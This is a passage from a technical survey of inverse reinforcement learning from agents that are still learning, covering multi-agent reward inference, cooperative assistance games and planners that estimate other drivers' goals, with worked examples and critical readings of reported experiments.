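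In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) replace the weighted features with a neural network, so the observer no longer has to choose features in advance. The observer does need to know the learning rate. A single episode contains too little data to fit a policy, so they pool 15 consecutive episodes and treat them as if one policy had produced them. Larger pools provide more data but mix policies that differ more. The researchers prove a bound on the resulting error, but with their discount factor of 0.999, it is informative only if the policy changes by less than about 0.002 percentage points per episode.

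In a 7×7 grid world, an agent trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8 and one trained on the true reward averaged 57.5, so the observer matched the learner without clearly beating it. The score was about 57.9 when the network that the observer used to copy the learner's policies had 8, 16 or 24 hidden units, but it fell to 46.9 with 32. The first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to show the general shape of the reward.

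### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied how much an observer gains from watching a demonstrator learn, and what happens if the observer misunderstands how the demonstrator learns. All the demonstrators were simulated, not human. Each one started with value estimates of zero for its actions, updated them from experience, and usually chose actions with higher estimates. For each reward on a list of candidates, the observer simulated what the demonstrator would have experienced and believed after every episode, and checked how well this predicted the next episode.

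In the paper's simplest example, one button usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana, so an expert's choice shows which fruit it prefers. If each button instead gives either fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to prefer one button, and its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. A learner doesn't know this yet, so if it presses a button, gets an apple and presses the same button again, it probably likes apples.

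Giles and Chan also built an environment with four candidate rewards that were shaped versions of each other, so an expert behaves identically under all four. As the observer watched a fairly rational learner for 500 episodes, the probability it assigned to the true reward approached 1. With soft policy improvement, Jacq and colleagues' learner reveals its reward only up to shaping because it knows the exact value of every action under its current policy, and shaping shifts all the values in a state equally. A learner that works from experience, by contrast, has estimates only for the actions it has tried. Shaping shifts those estimates and leaves the untried actions at zero, which changes what the learner does next.

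A learner can reveal more or less about its reward than an expert does. In a 5×5 grid world with 25 candidate rewards, the learner revealed more than the expert when choices were noisy (a rationality of 2) but less when they were precise (a rationality of 10). In small random environments, one episode from a learner contained less information than one from an expert, but 200 episodes from a learner contained more than 200 from an expert. An expert keeps demonstrating the same good behaviour, while a learner reacts to many different outcomes.

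### The cost of a wrong assumption

In the same grid world, Giles and Chan had an observer treat a learner as an expert whose policy never changed. The observer initially gave the true reward a probability of 4%, and after 181 episodes the probability was barely higher. A beginner wanders because it doesn't know where the rewards are, and the observer probably mistook it for an expert that didn't care about them. The early episodes misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. Treating an expert as a learner hurt the inference about as much.

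Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less damage than ignoring learning altogether, though the most extreme errors were about as bad. Giles and Chan varied, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the learner relied on complete outcomes rather than its own earlier estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. In these tests the observer knew the environment and the learner's rationality, and the wrong rules all belonged to the same family as the right one. The 2019 method's failure on a gradient learner suggests that a mistake about the family can matter more.

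### What can be guaranteed about a learner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, as in the auctions, can find the learner's best action but not its full reward function. The observer can do nearly as well as the learner by copying the learner's previous action. But if the learner always chooses action 1, the observer can't tell whether action 1 is much better than the others or all the actions are equally good, because the learner has no regret in either case. The bidders in the Bing auctions revealed more because Microsoft could calculate what other bids would have won.

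Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a learner that keeps choosing actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their estimated rewards, and whose estimates converge to the true rewards. If the observer knows the learner's rationality, it can estimate the rewards from the logarithms of the action frequencies over the whole record, and its average error goes to zero. In the example with rewards 1 and 0, such a learner would choose the worse action 27% of the time for ever, so it would always have regret. The observer can infer from these mistakes how much worse the other actions are.

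In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that an observer can also recover the rewards from a low-regret learner if the observer knows its algorithm. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Some algorithms give each option an optimistic score that falls as the learner tries it more often, and always choose the option with the highest score. How often such a learner chooses an option therefore indicates how good it seemed. But good learners soon choose poor options only rarely, which limits what the observer can infer about them. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in estimating an option's reward can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. For a typical efficient learner, that number grows only with the logarithm of time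 for poor options, so going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers this limit by just 29%.

A learner acts on its beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong if it has been unlucky. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover the learner's current beliefs about the differences in reward between options, instead of the true differences. Their learner chooses each option with a probability that depends on the option's estimated reward and on how uncertain that estimate is. The observer can calculate the uncertainty from how often the learner has tried each option, if it knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are. It can then work backwards from the choice probabilities to the estimates.

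This works while the learner is exploring but breaks down as the learner settles on one option, because a limited number of rounds can't then pin down the reward gap. In the two-action formula, choosing an action 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6 and choosing it 99.9% of the time implies 6.9, but a hundred rounds could easily look the same in both cases. Petriconi and colleagues also bound the error when the learner's rule differs slightly from the assumed one, and in simulations with four options the error stayed limited for several other algorithms.

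### Combining imperfect demonstrators

The observer can avoid modelling the learning process if it knows roughly how good each demonstration is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several demonstrators with fixed but flawed policies. The observer states an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all of these limits, much as Nekipelov and colleagues kept the values that implied small regret. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies them, so Kim and colleagues choose, from the reward functions that remain, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy.

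They prove that the demonstrators don't have to be nearly optimal if their strengths cover enough of the task. In a 20×20 grid world with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. This shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

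A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required five tools. There were five demonstrators, and each could use one tool correctly. The inferred reward was higher for a correct solution than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method.

Successive versions of a learner could in principle serve as the imperfect demonstrators, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this. The observer would then need a limit for each version instead of a learning rule. A limit that is too low could exclude the true reward, and limits that are too high would rule out very few rewards.

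## Agents that learn and infer each other's rewards at the same time

In the previous section, one agent learned while another watched. Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, extended the method of Jacq and colleagues to Markov games in which every agent learns and tries to infer the others' rewards. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars from different companies share a motorway. One company might care most about speed and the other about safety. Each car sees the other's position and actions, but not its policy or rewards.

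Their method, MA-LfL, doesn't assume that the agents are in equilibrium. It assumes instead that they all learn by the same rule, which has two phases per round:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed for some episodes. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, averaged over what the others do.
2. All agents update at once by soft policy improvement with temperature $\tau$.

In the first phase the co-players' policies don't change, so each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the single-agent derivation carries over.

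### What one update reveals

Let $\pi_i$ be agent $i$'s policy before the update, $\pi_i^{\text{new}}$ its policy afterwards, and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies that the co-players used while agent $i$ was estimating its values. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[\bar R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]=\tau\ln\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s)+\tau\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i},\,s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_i^{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big],$$

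where $\bar R_i$ is the agent's true reward plus some shaping. The right-hand side is the single-agent formula with an extra average over the co-players' actions. The left-hand side is where the game makes a difference. An observer learns only what each of the agent's actions earns on average against the co-players' current policies, and not what it earns against any particular action of theirs.

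The formula holds even if the update makes everyone worse off, which can easily happen when agents update simultaneously. Suppose two players each earn 1 when their actions match. Player 1 chooses action 1 60% of the time and player 2 chooses it 40% of the time, so they match in 48% of rounds. With a temperature of 0.1, each player moves towards the other's old strategy. Player 1 lowers its share of action 1 to 12% and player 2 raises its share to 88%, so they now match in only 21% of rounds.

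The formula gives the right answer whether or not the updates succeed, because recovery depends on how the agents calculate them. For player 1, the difference between the two actions is $0.1\times\ln(0.12/0.88)\approx-0.2$, and action 1 did earn 0.2 less than action 2 against player 2's old policy. (The KL term is the same for both actions here, so it cancels.) An observer who assumed that every change was an improvement might instead conclude that the players dislike matching.

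### How a co-player's learning adds information

The table shows the row player's payoffs in two different games:

| Row player's action | Game A, co-player plays 1 | Game A, co-player plays 2 | Game B, co-player plays 1 | Game B, co-player plays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In game A the row player wants to match the co-player. In game B action 1 is better whatever the co-player does. But against a co-player who plays each action half the time, action 1 earns 1.5 on average and action 2 earns 0.5 in both games. At temperature 1, the row player's update gives action 1 a probability of 73% in either game, so the observer can't tell which game it is watching.

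Now suppose the co-player learns too, and starts playing its action 1 with 80% probability. In game A, the row player's actions are now worth 2.4 and 0.2, and its next update raises its probability of playing action 1 to 90%. In game B, they are worth 1.8 and 0.8, so that probability stays at 73%.

The observer can also work out the payoff differences without having a list of candidate games. Let $x$ be how much more action 1 earns than action 2 when the co-player plays 1, and $y$ the same difference when it plays 2. In game A, the two updates give

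$$0.5x+0.5y=1,\qquad 0.8x+0.2y=2.2,$$

and the only solution is $x=3$ and $y=-1$. A bonus that depends only on the co-player's action would still go unnoticed.

This works only if a co-player with $m$ actions plays at least $m$ sufficiently different mixes. Small changes in the mix also give much less accurate estimates than large ones, because the observer finds $x-y$ by dividing the change in the average difference by the change in the co-player's probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80%, the division multiplies any error in the measured change by about 3, compared with 100 if it rises only to 51%.

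In games with several states, a change in the co-player's policy also changes where the agent's actions lead. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of whether two environments are different enough to reveal a reward that depends on the state and the agent's own action. Let $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. If an entropy-regularised expert pursues the same reward in both, an observer can recover that reward up to a constant if and only if

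$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2N_S-1,$$

where $N_S$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of actions. The observer has $2N_S$ unknowns, namely the value of every state in each environment. The test asks whether the two policies determine all of them except for one overall constant.

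Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's reward if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A co-player who wanders around without reacting to anyone is like this. If the agent gets a bonus whenever the co-player is in a certain place, the bonus doesn't affect the agent's choices, so an observer can't infer it from them. The theorem is about experts who have finished learning, and it doesn't cover games A and B, where the co-player's actions affect the reward directly.

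Using the test on estimated transitions is risky because small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the observer can impose any transition probabilities, the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. But someone watching agents learn can use only the changes the agents happen to make.

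### The offline algorithm

In the offline version, agent $j$ infers agent $i$'s reward after learning is over, using the same steps as the single-agent algorithm. Agent $j$ estimates agent $i$'s policy in each round, uses the recovery formula to compute a target for each update, and looks for one reward function that fits all the targets, up to shaping.

Combining many updates could let the observer distinguish games like A and B. But the loss function as printed compares the reward for each joint action directly with the target, which is an average over the co-players' actions. In game A, the targets imply differences of 1 and 2.2, so this fit would put both $x$ and $y$ between those numbers, although the true values are 3 and −1. Averaging the candidate reward over the co-players' estimated policies before comparing it with the target would avoid the problem, which doesn't arise if rewards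 depend only on the state.

### Inferring rewards during learning

In the semi-online version, agent $j$ adjusts its estimate of agent $i$'s reward after every round. It can then use the estimate to predict agent $i$'s next update and check the prediction when the update comes. Caliskan and colleagues prove that if the predicted and actual log-probabilities differ by less than $\delta$ for every state and action, the error in the averaged reward, up to shaping, is less than

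$$\epsilon=\delta\,\tau\,(1+\gamma).$$

With $\delta=0.1$, $\tau=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the error is below 0.095. The condition is strict because log-probabilities are sensitive to rare actions. For example, predicting 1% for an action whose true probability is 2% means $\delta$ is at least 0.69. Since the bound applies to averages, it also doesn't rule out confusing A with B. While the co-player mixes evenly, an observer who assumes game B predicts the row player's update in game A perfectly, even though all four assumed payoffs are off by 1.

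The agents in this scheme infer each other's rewards but don't act on what they infer. Each agent keeps updating its policy by soft policy iteration. If a car began to plan around what it had inferred about another car, it would no longer be following that rule, and the other car's inferences about it would no longer be justified.

Earlier methods let agents act on their inferences but assumed some form of equilibrium. Etesami and Straehle (2020), in *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents*, propose an algorithm in which an agent guesses its opponents' rewards, computes the noisy equilibrium that would follow, and corrects its guesses when the opponents behave differently. In their experiments the players already knew each other's rewards, so this algorithm remained untested. *LUCIDGames* (2020) estimates other players' objectives during the interaction and uses them to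 plan the agent's next moves, assuming that everyone plays a Nash equilibrium. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, take a similar approach for an agent that sees only part of the state, and they ran their planner in real time in two hardware experiments. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), a learner that knows its own reward infers an expert's reward while interacting with it, but the expert is not learning.

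### The grid experiment

Caliskan and colleagues tested MA-LfL with two agents on a 3×3 grid. Both agents start in the top left corner, head for the bottom right corner, and go back to the start when they get there. The transitions were deterministic and known. In one setting, both agents wanted to be close to the goal and far from each other. In the other setting, both still wanted to be close to the goal, but one wanted to stay near the other agent while that agent wanted to keep away. The table gives the linear (Pearson) correlations between the inferred and true rewards:

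| Setting | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep away | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| One follows, one keeps away | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The paper's abstract calls this a "high positive correlation", which is generous, because a correlation of 0.54 means the estimates account for about 29% of the variation in the true rewards, and 0.44 means about 19%. The estimates did improve as the agents' policies improved, and the method needed only ten rounds of updates.

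As a baseline, Caliskan and colleagues also correlated the estimates with the wrong rewards, for example by comparing the estimate for an agent that keeps away with the true reward of one that follows. These correlations were 0.32 and 0.40, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the right rewards. The researchers attributed the correlations with the wrong rewards to the similar structure of the two rewards, which both include the distance to the goal.

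That shared part makes the results hard to interpret. A guess that each agent cares only about being near the goal would have a correlation of about 0.74 with both true rewards, if all 81 combinations of positions count equally. That is higher than any correlation MA-LfL achieved. The estimates did fit the right reward better than the wrong one, so they probably contain some information about what the agents want from each other. But the experiment is weak evidence that the method can recover the part of the reward that involves other agents.

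Correlation may also understate how accurate the inferred rewards are. The theory guarantees recovery of the reward only up to shaping, and shaping can lower the correlation without changing anyone's behaviour. On their single-agent grid, Jacq and colleagues recovered the true reward almost perfectly, up to a constant, when the observer knew the exact policies and looked for a reward that depended only on the state. Caliskan and colleagues had to estimate the policies and let the inferred reward depend on actions as well, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is real error. They report only correlations. Measuring how well the inferred rewards predict the agents' next updates would have avoided this problem.

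The true rewards in both settings depend only on the agents' positions, so the experiment also provides little evidence about games like A and B, where the payoff depends on the combination of actions. The experiment did not include agents that learn in other ways. Caliskan and colleagues expect the method to work with PPO, which also collects data with a fixed policy before each update. They expect more trouble with algorithms that change the policy after every step, because the observer then sees little data from any one policy. Pooling neighbouring episodes, as Sivakumar and colleagues did for a single learner, might help.

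### Inferring a shared payoff rule

Sometimes a common rule sets the players' payoffs, such as a platform's formula for paying drivers or a city's congestion charge. Economists call this rule a mechanism. It takes everyone's actions and returns a payoff for each player. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to reconstruct the mechanism from a record of the actions players take while learning. DIML can represent the mechanism with a neural network, so the observer doesn't need to know its form.

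DIML assumes that each player $i$ keeps a score for each of its actions. After round $t$, the player moves all its scores towards what the actions would have earned against the co-players' actual choices:

$$Q_i(a,t+1)=(1-\eta)\,Q_i(a,t)+\eta\,u_i\big(a,a_{-i}(t)\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is the payoff under the rule and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The player then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda Q_i}$, apart from occasional random exploration, where $\lambda$ is the player's rationality. To fit the rule, DIML does the following:

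1. Start with a guess at the rule.
2. For every round and player, use the guess to calculate what each possible action would have paid, keeping the other players' recorded actions as they were.
3. Update the scores, and calculate how probable they make the player's next recorded action.
4. Adjust the neural network to make the whole record more probable, and repeat from step 2.

This kind of learner reacts to individual rounds, so it can reveal more about its rewards than one that averages over many episodes. Games A and B show this when scores start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5 and the rationality is 1. In the second round of game A, the row player chooses action 1 with probability 82% if the co-player played 1 in the first round, and 38% if the co-player played 2. In game B, the probability is 62% either way. The observer can therefore tell the games apart even if the co-player always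 plays each action with equal probability.

This relies on the strong assumption that players find out what reward every action would have given, including the ones they didn't take. A driver who takes the motorway usually doesn't know exactly how long the back roads would have taken.

An and Du prove that, for any combination of co-players' actions, the choice probabilities determine the differences between a player's payoffs if the observer knows $\lambda$. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can find these differences only up to scale. The proof uses a simpler model, in which players have no memory and respond directly to their co-players' current actions. The proof that the estimates converge to the truth also assumes independent observations, but in a record of agents learning, each choice depends on earlier ones. These results therefore make it plausible that DIML works on learning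 agents, but don't prove it.

The experiments used simulated players who learned by the assumed rule. They covered randomly generated neural network games with four players and five actions, a congestion charge and a public goods subsidy with three players and seven actions, and larger games with 40 to 300 players. In the larger games, a player's payoff depended only on its own action and on how many others chose each action. An and Du measured the error in the inferred payoff differences on new trajectories. They also changed the players' learning parameters and checked whether the inferred rule still predicted how the simulated players would play.

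With the random networks, DIML had lower errors on both measures than a method that fitted a separate payoff for every joint action. For the congestion charge and the subsidy, a method given the correct form of the rule did best, with almost zero error in the payoff differences. DIML came fairly close without being given the form. In the larger games, DIML's errors in the payoff differences stayed very small, but its predictions of the players' joint behaviour got worse as the number of players grew.

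DIML did much worse when it assumed the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong rationality. With the random networks, the error grew during training. Part of this may just be an error in the scale of the payoffs, which depends on the assumed rationality. DIML still assumed the right family of learning rules in these tests, and An and Du did not test players who learned in an entirely different way. They also warn that DIML can fail if the players explore too little, or if the payoff rule changes while play is being recorded. Such changes could be a problem on real platforms, whose rules An and Du describe as often adaptive.

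## Acting with partners and opponents whose goals are unknown

Caliskan and colleagues' agents inferred each other's rewards but never acted on those inferences. An agent that has to act before it knows its co-player's goals will make mistakes, but it has an advantage over a passive observer because its actions change the co-player's situation, which can reveal preferences that did not show before.

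*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a helper that shares its partner's reward but doesn't know what it is. In one example, the partner walks through a maze towards a target and the helper unlocks doors. At the start of each episode, the helper commits to a policy and tells it to the partner. The partner, who knows the reward, then chooses a best response. The helper sees this response but never the reward, and commits to a new policy for the next episode.

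### How the helper learns the reward

Once the helper has committed to a policy, it becomes part of the partner's environment, like the fixed co-players in earlier sections. But the helper chooses its policy, and so chooses the transition function the partner faces. In the maze, each policy amounts to a different layout. Each response from the partner gives the helper a new set of Ng and Russell's inequalities, and the true reward must satisfy every set.

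Suppose there are three rooms worth 0, 0.3 and 1, and the helper knows which is worst and which is best but not how good the middle one is. It commits to a policy under which one of the partner's actions leads to the middle room, while the other leads to the best room with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. The partner gambles if $p$ is above 0.3 and takes the middle room if $p$ is below it. With $p=0.5$ the partner gambles, so the middle room is worth at most 0.5. With $p=0.25$ it takes the middle room, which must be worth at least 0.25. Each episode halves the range, which is about 0.001 wide after ten episodes. An observer who only saw the choice at $p=0.5$ would learn only that the middle room is worth at most 0.5.

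Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the helper can create any transition probabilities, the partner's response to one well-chosen policy can determine the whole reward function, up to scale and a constant. In the example, such a policy would set $p=0.3$ and offer the same choice in two states. If the partner takes the middle room in one state and gambles in the other, it must be indifferent, so the middle room is worth exactly 0.3. But the helper has to guess this value before it can choose the policy, so the theorem only lets the helper check a guess. The check also depends on how the partner breaks ties. If it took the middle room both times, the helper would learn only that the room is worth at least 0.3.

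### When the helper has little influence

Kleine Büning and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that the helper has complete control over the transitions. At the other extreme, if the helper's policy doesn't affect the transitions at all, every episode produces the same inequalities, and the helper learns no more than a passive observer would. This does no harm in their setting, because the reward depends only on the state, so a helper that can't influence the state can't lower the reward by guessing wrong.

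The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose the partner walks down a corridor with no turnings, and the helper decides which of two rooms opens at the end. One room is worth 1 and the other 0. The partner walks down the corridor whichever room it wants, so the helper can't learn its preference by watching, and a helper that guesses wrong loses 1 in every episode.

Their algorithm comes with a guarantee under an assumption that rules out such cases. If a wrong reward would lead to a bad joint policy, the partner must have a best response that contradicts that reward. The algorithm repeats three steps:

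1. Pick a reward function that is consistent with all the responses so far, using a randomly chosen criterion.
2. Compute the best joint policy for that reward, and commit to the helper's half of it.
3. Observe the partner's response and add the new inequalities.

The helper here acts on a guess instead of looking for informative policies. A wrong guess either still leads to good cooperation or eventually produces a response that rules it out. If the partner also breaks ties at random, the helper's average loss compared with the best joint policy goes to zero.

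When the partner makes mistakes, the helper assumes the partner chooses noisily, as in the maximum entropy models, and estimates the reward and the partner's rationality together. Planning also becomes harder, because the best policy to commit to may depend on where the episode starts.

The researchers tested both versions with simulated partners. In one task, the partner steered a cart around a 7×7 grid with three rewards, and the helper could unlock two of the doors around the cart at each step. The other tasks were randomly generated and had 200 states. After a few episodes with an optimal partner, the helper lost much less per episode than one that had seen only the response to the first policy. With an imperfect partner, more data under the same policy also helped, but data under new policies helped much more. All these partners knew the helper's policy in advance. Kleine Büning and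 colleagues leave open what happens when the partner has to infer it from the helper's actions.

### A partner who teaches

The partner in this design does whatever is best in the current episode and leaves the learning to the helper. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) earlier described a game in which the human also considers what the robot will learn. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the same reward, which gives the human a reason to teach.

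In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A human who cared only about the first two items would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would misinterpret this choice as showing that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, because it assumes the human is maximising the immediate reward.

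Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid, with 500 random reward functions and a robot that used maximum entropy inference. The robot did better after watching a simulated human take an instructive path than after watching one take the most rewarding path. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's choices. A robot that assumes the choices are random learns nothing from a path, while one that assumes they are perfect cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same path.

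The best joint policy depends only on the state and the robot's current beliefs about the reward, so it is much easier to compute than in most cooperative games with private information. But the computation assumes that both players follow the same plan. If the human chooses an action to signal a preference and the robot doesn't know what the action means, the signal fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem for later work.

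*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) solves a version of the assistance game in which a human and an assistant play repeatedly and the human's preferences can change every round. The sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on how the two play. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees how much reward they both got. The human's algorithm plans for both players but rarely changes its plan, so the assistant can find its half of the plan by trial and error.

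With these algorithms, the players' average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the remaining shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows the algorithm, and real people might not.

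Larger problems are also becoming practical. Earlier experiments mostly used small grids and about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, whereas the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write that the *AssistanceZero* algorithm succeeds in experiments but has no proof that it plays optimally.

### Reconstructing what teammates believed

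In many teams, each player has its own goals and nobody knows the others'. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, infer rewards from a record of such a team. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for attributing goals and beliefs to others.) Their observer starts with a few baseline profiles, which are ready-made reward functions that a player might plausibly have. It then works in two stages:

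1. For each player, go through the record and update the probability $b(m)$ of every profile $m$ after each action $a$, using $b_{\text{new}}(m)\propto P(a\mid m)\,b(m)$. The result represents what a teammate could have believed about that player at each moment.
2. Infer each player's reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, simulating its teammates according to those changing beliefs.

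For example, suppose a teammate is equally likely to be helpful or focused on its own task. It answers a call for help, which a helpful player does 80% of the time and a task-focused player 20% of the time, so the probability that it is helpful rises to 80%. Then it searches a room, which a helpful player does 30% of the time and a task-focused player 60% of the time, so the probability falls to 67%.

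Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue team with a Medic and an Explorer. Either could search for victims, but both had to be in the same place to evacuate one. The data consisted of 16 runs of 25 steps, in which the players knew each other's rewards. The table shows the Explorer's inferred reward weights for different sets of profiles. The last column shows how far its simulated behaviour was from the recorded behaviour, measured by the total difference in feature counts:

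| Profiles for the teammate | Going to a caller | Searching | Evacuating | Difference in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (True reward of the Explorer) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| True profile only | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| True, opposite and random | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| Random, task-only and social-only | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.26 |

The first row isn't zero because simulated runs vary even with the true reward. By that standard, all three sets of profiles reproduced the Explorer's behaviour well. Wu and colleagues describe the weights in the last two rows as very close to those obtained with the true profile, but for the Explorer they clearly aren't, since the weight on evacuating ranges from 0.17 to 0.76. For the Medic, the three sets were similar but wrong. They put the weight on evacuating at 0.25 to 0.28, when it was really 0.63, and greatly overestimated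 the weight on waiting. As with the methods that assume equilibrium, reproducing behaviour well is little evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

The choice of profiles can also make inference fail altogether. When the observer assumed that each teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights never converged. An Explorer that avoids evacuations would leave the Medic unable to complete any, so no reward for the Medic could explain the recorded evacuations. Leaving out the true profile did not noticeably harm inference, provided the other profiles were reasonable.

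In another test, the players themselves started out unsure whether their teammate had its true goals, the opposite goals or none, and updated their beliefs as they played. The method again reproduced their behaviour about as well as a rerun with the true rewards would have. This test is the closest to real teams of strangers, but Wu and colleagues don't report the weights inferred from it. They suggest adding inferred rewards to the set of profiles and repeating the process, which might make the initial choice of profiles matter less.

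### Beliefs as a separate part of the model

The same behaviour can imply opposite rewards, depending on what the player believed. Suppose a player gets $x$ for matching its co-player and 0 otherwise, and chooses action 1 73% of the time with a rationality parameter of 1. If it expected the co-player to choose action 1 with 90% probability, then $x$ is about 1.25. If it expected 10%, then $x$ is about −1.25, so the player wants to mismatch.

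MA-UITD, the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, makes this dependence explicit. When it averages over the other players' actions to value one of a player's own, the weights represent what that player believes the others will do. Different theories of strategic thinking then become different choices of belief. In a noisy equilibrium, the belief equals the others' actual policies. In level-$k$ reasoning, each player believes that the others think one step less far ahead than it does. (How to form beliefs about a co-player's strategy is the subject of a later section.)

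Fitting adjusts the values until the recorded actions score higher than alternatives, and keeps the predicted features of future states consistent from each step to the next. Unlike MAMQL, the method also works when actions are continuous, such as movements of any length and direction. With continuous actions, the inferred rewards had correlations with the true rewards of 0.83 in cooperative navigation, about 0.65 in the gem-collecting game, and 0.72 and 0.34 for the two sides of a pushing contest.

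In practice, Zhang and colleagues set each player's beliefs to the actual frequencies of the others' actions. If a player misjudged the others, its inferred preferences would therefore differ from its real ones. In Wu and colleagues' work, players' beliefs can be wrong and can change during play, but they are limited to the chosen profiles. Zhang and colleagues propose inferring beliefs and rewards together as a next step. They claim only to find rewards that are compatible with behaviour, not the unique true ones.

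### Estimating other drivers' goals while driving

A robot in traffic has to learn about the other players while planning its own path. Liu and colleagues designed a planner that re-estimates the other players' objectives at every step. Each player in their model chooses a path that minimises an objective, such as its deviation from its preferred lane and speed, while respecting limits such as not colliding. The robot assumes that everyone's paths form a generalised Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where the paths open to each player depend on the paths the others take.

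In the simulations, the robot does the following every tenth of a second:

1. It solves the game for the past second, using its latest guess about the others' goals, and compares the resulting paths with what it saw.
2. It calculates how the equilibrium would shift if the goals were slightly different, and adjusts its guess to improve the fit. It repeats this up to 30 times.
3. It solves the game for the next second with the new guess, carries out the first movement of its own plan, and starts again.

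The second step is possible because the conditions for an equilibrium can be written as equations $F(z,\theta)=0$, where $z$ describes the solution and $\theta$ the unknown goals. Away from the limits, the solution responds to a small change in the goals according to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}.$$

Quantities that are held at a limit, such as a car already at top speed, don't respond to small changes.

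Solving a game helps the robot interpret reactions to itself. When a driver brakes because the robot is merging in front of them, the robot could wrongly infer that the driver prefers to go slowly. It can avoid this mistake because its model predicts the braking.

Liu and colleagues simulated a robot car joining a busy road, with 100 trials for each number of players. The table gives the number of trials with collisions and, for seven players, the average error in the predicted paths:

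| Method | 3 players | 5 players | 7 players | Path error, 7 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues' planner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.89 m |
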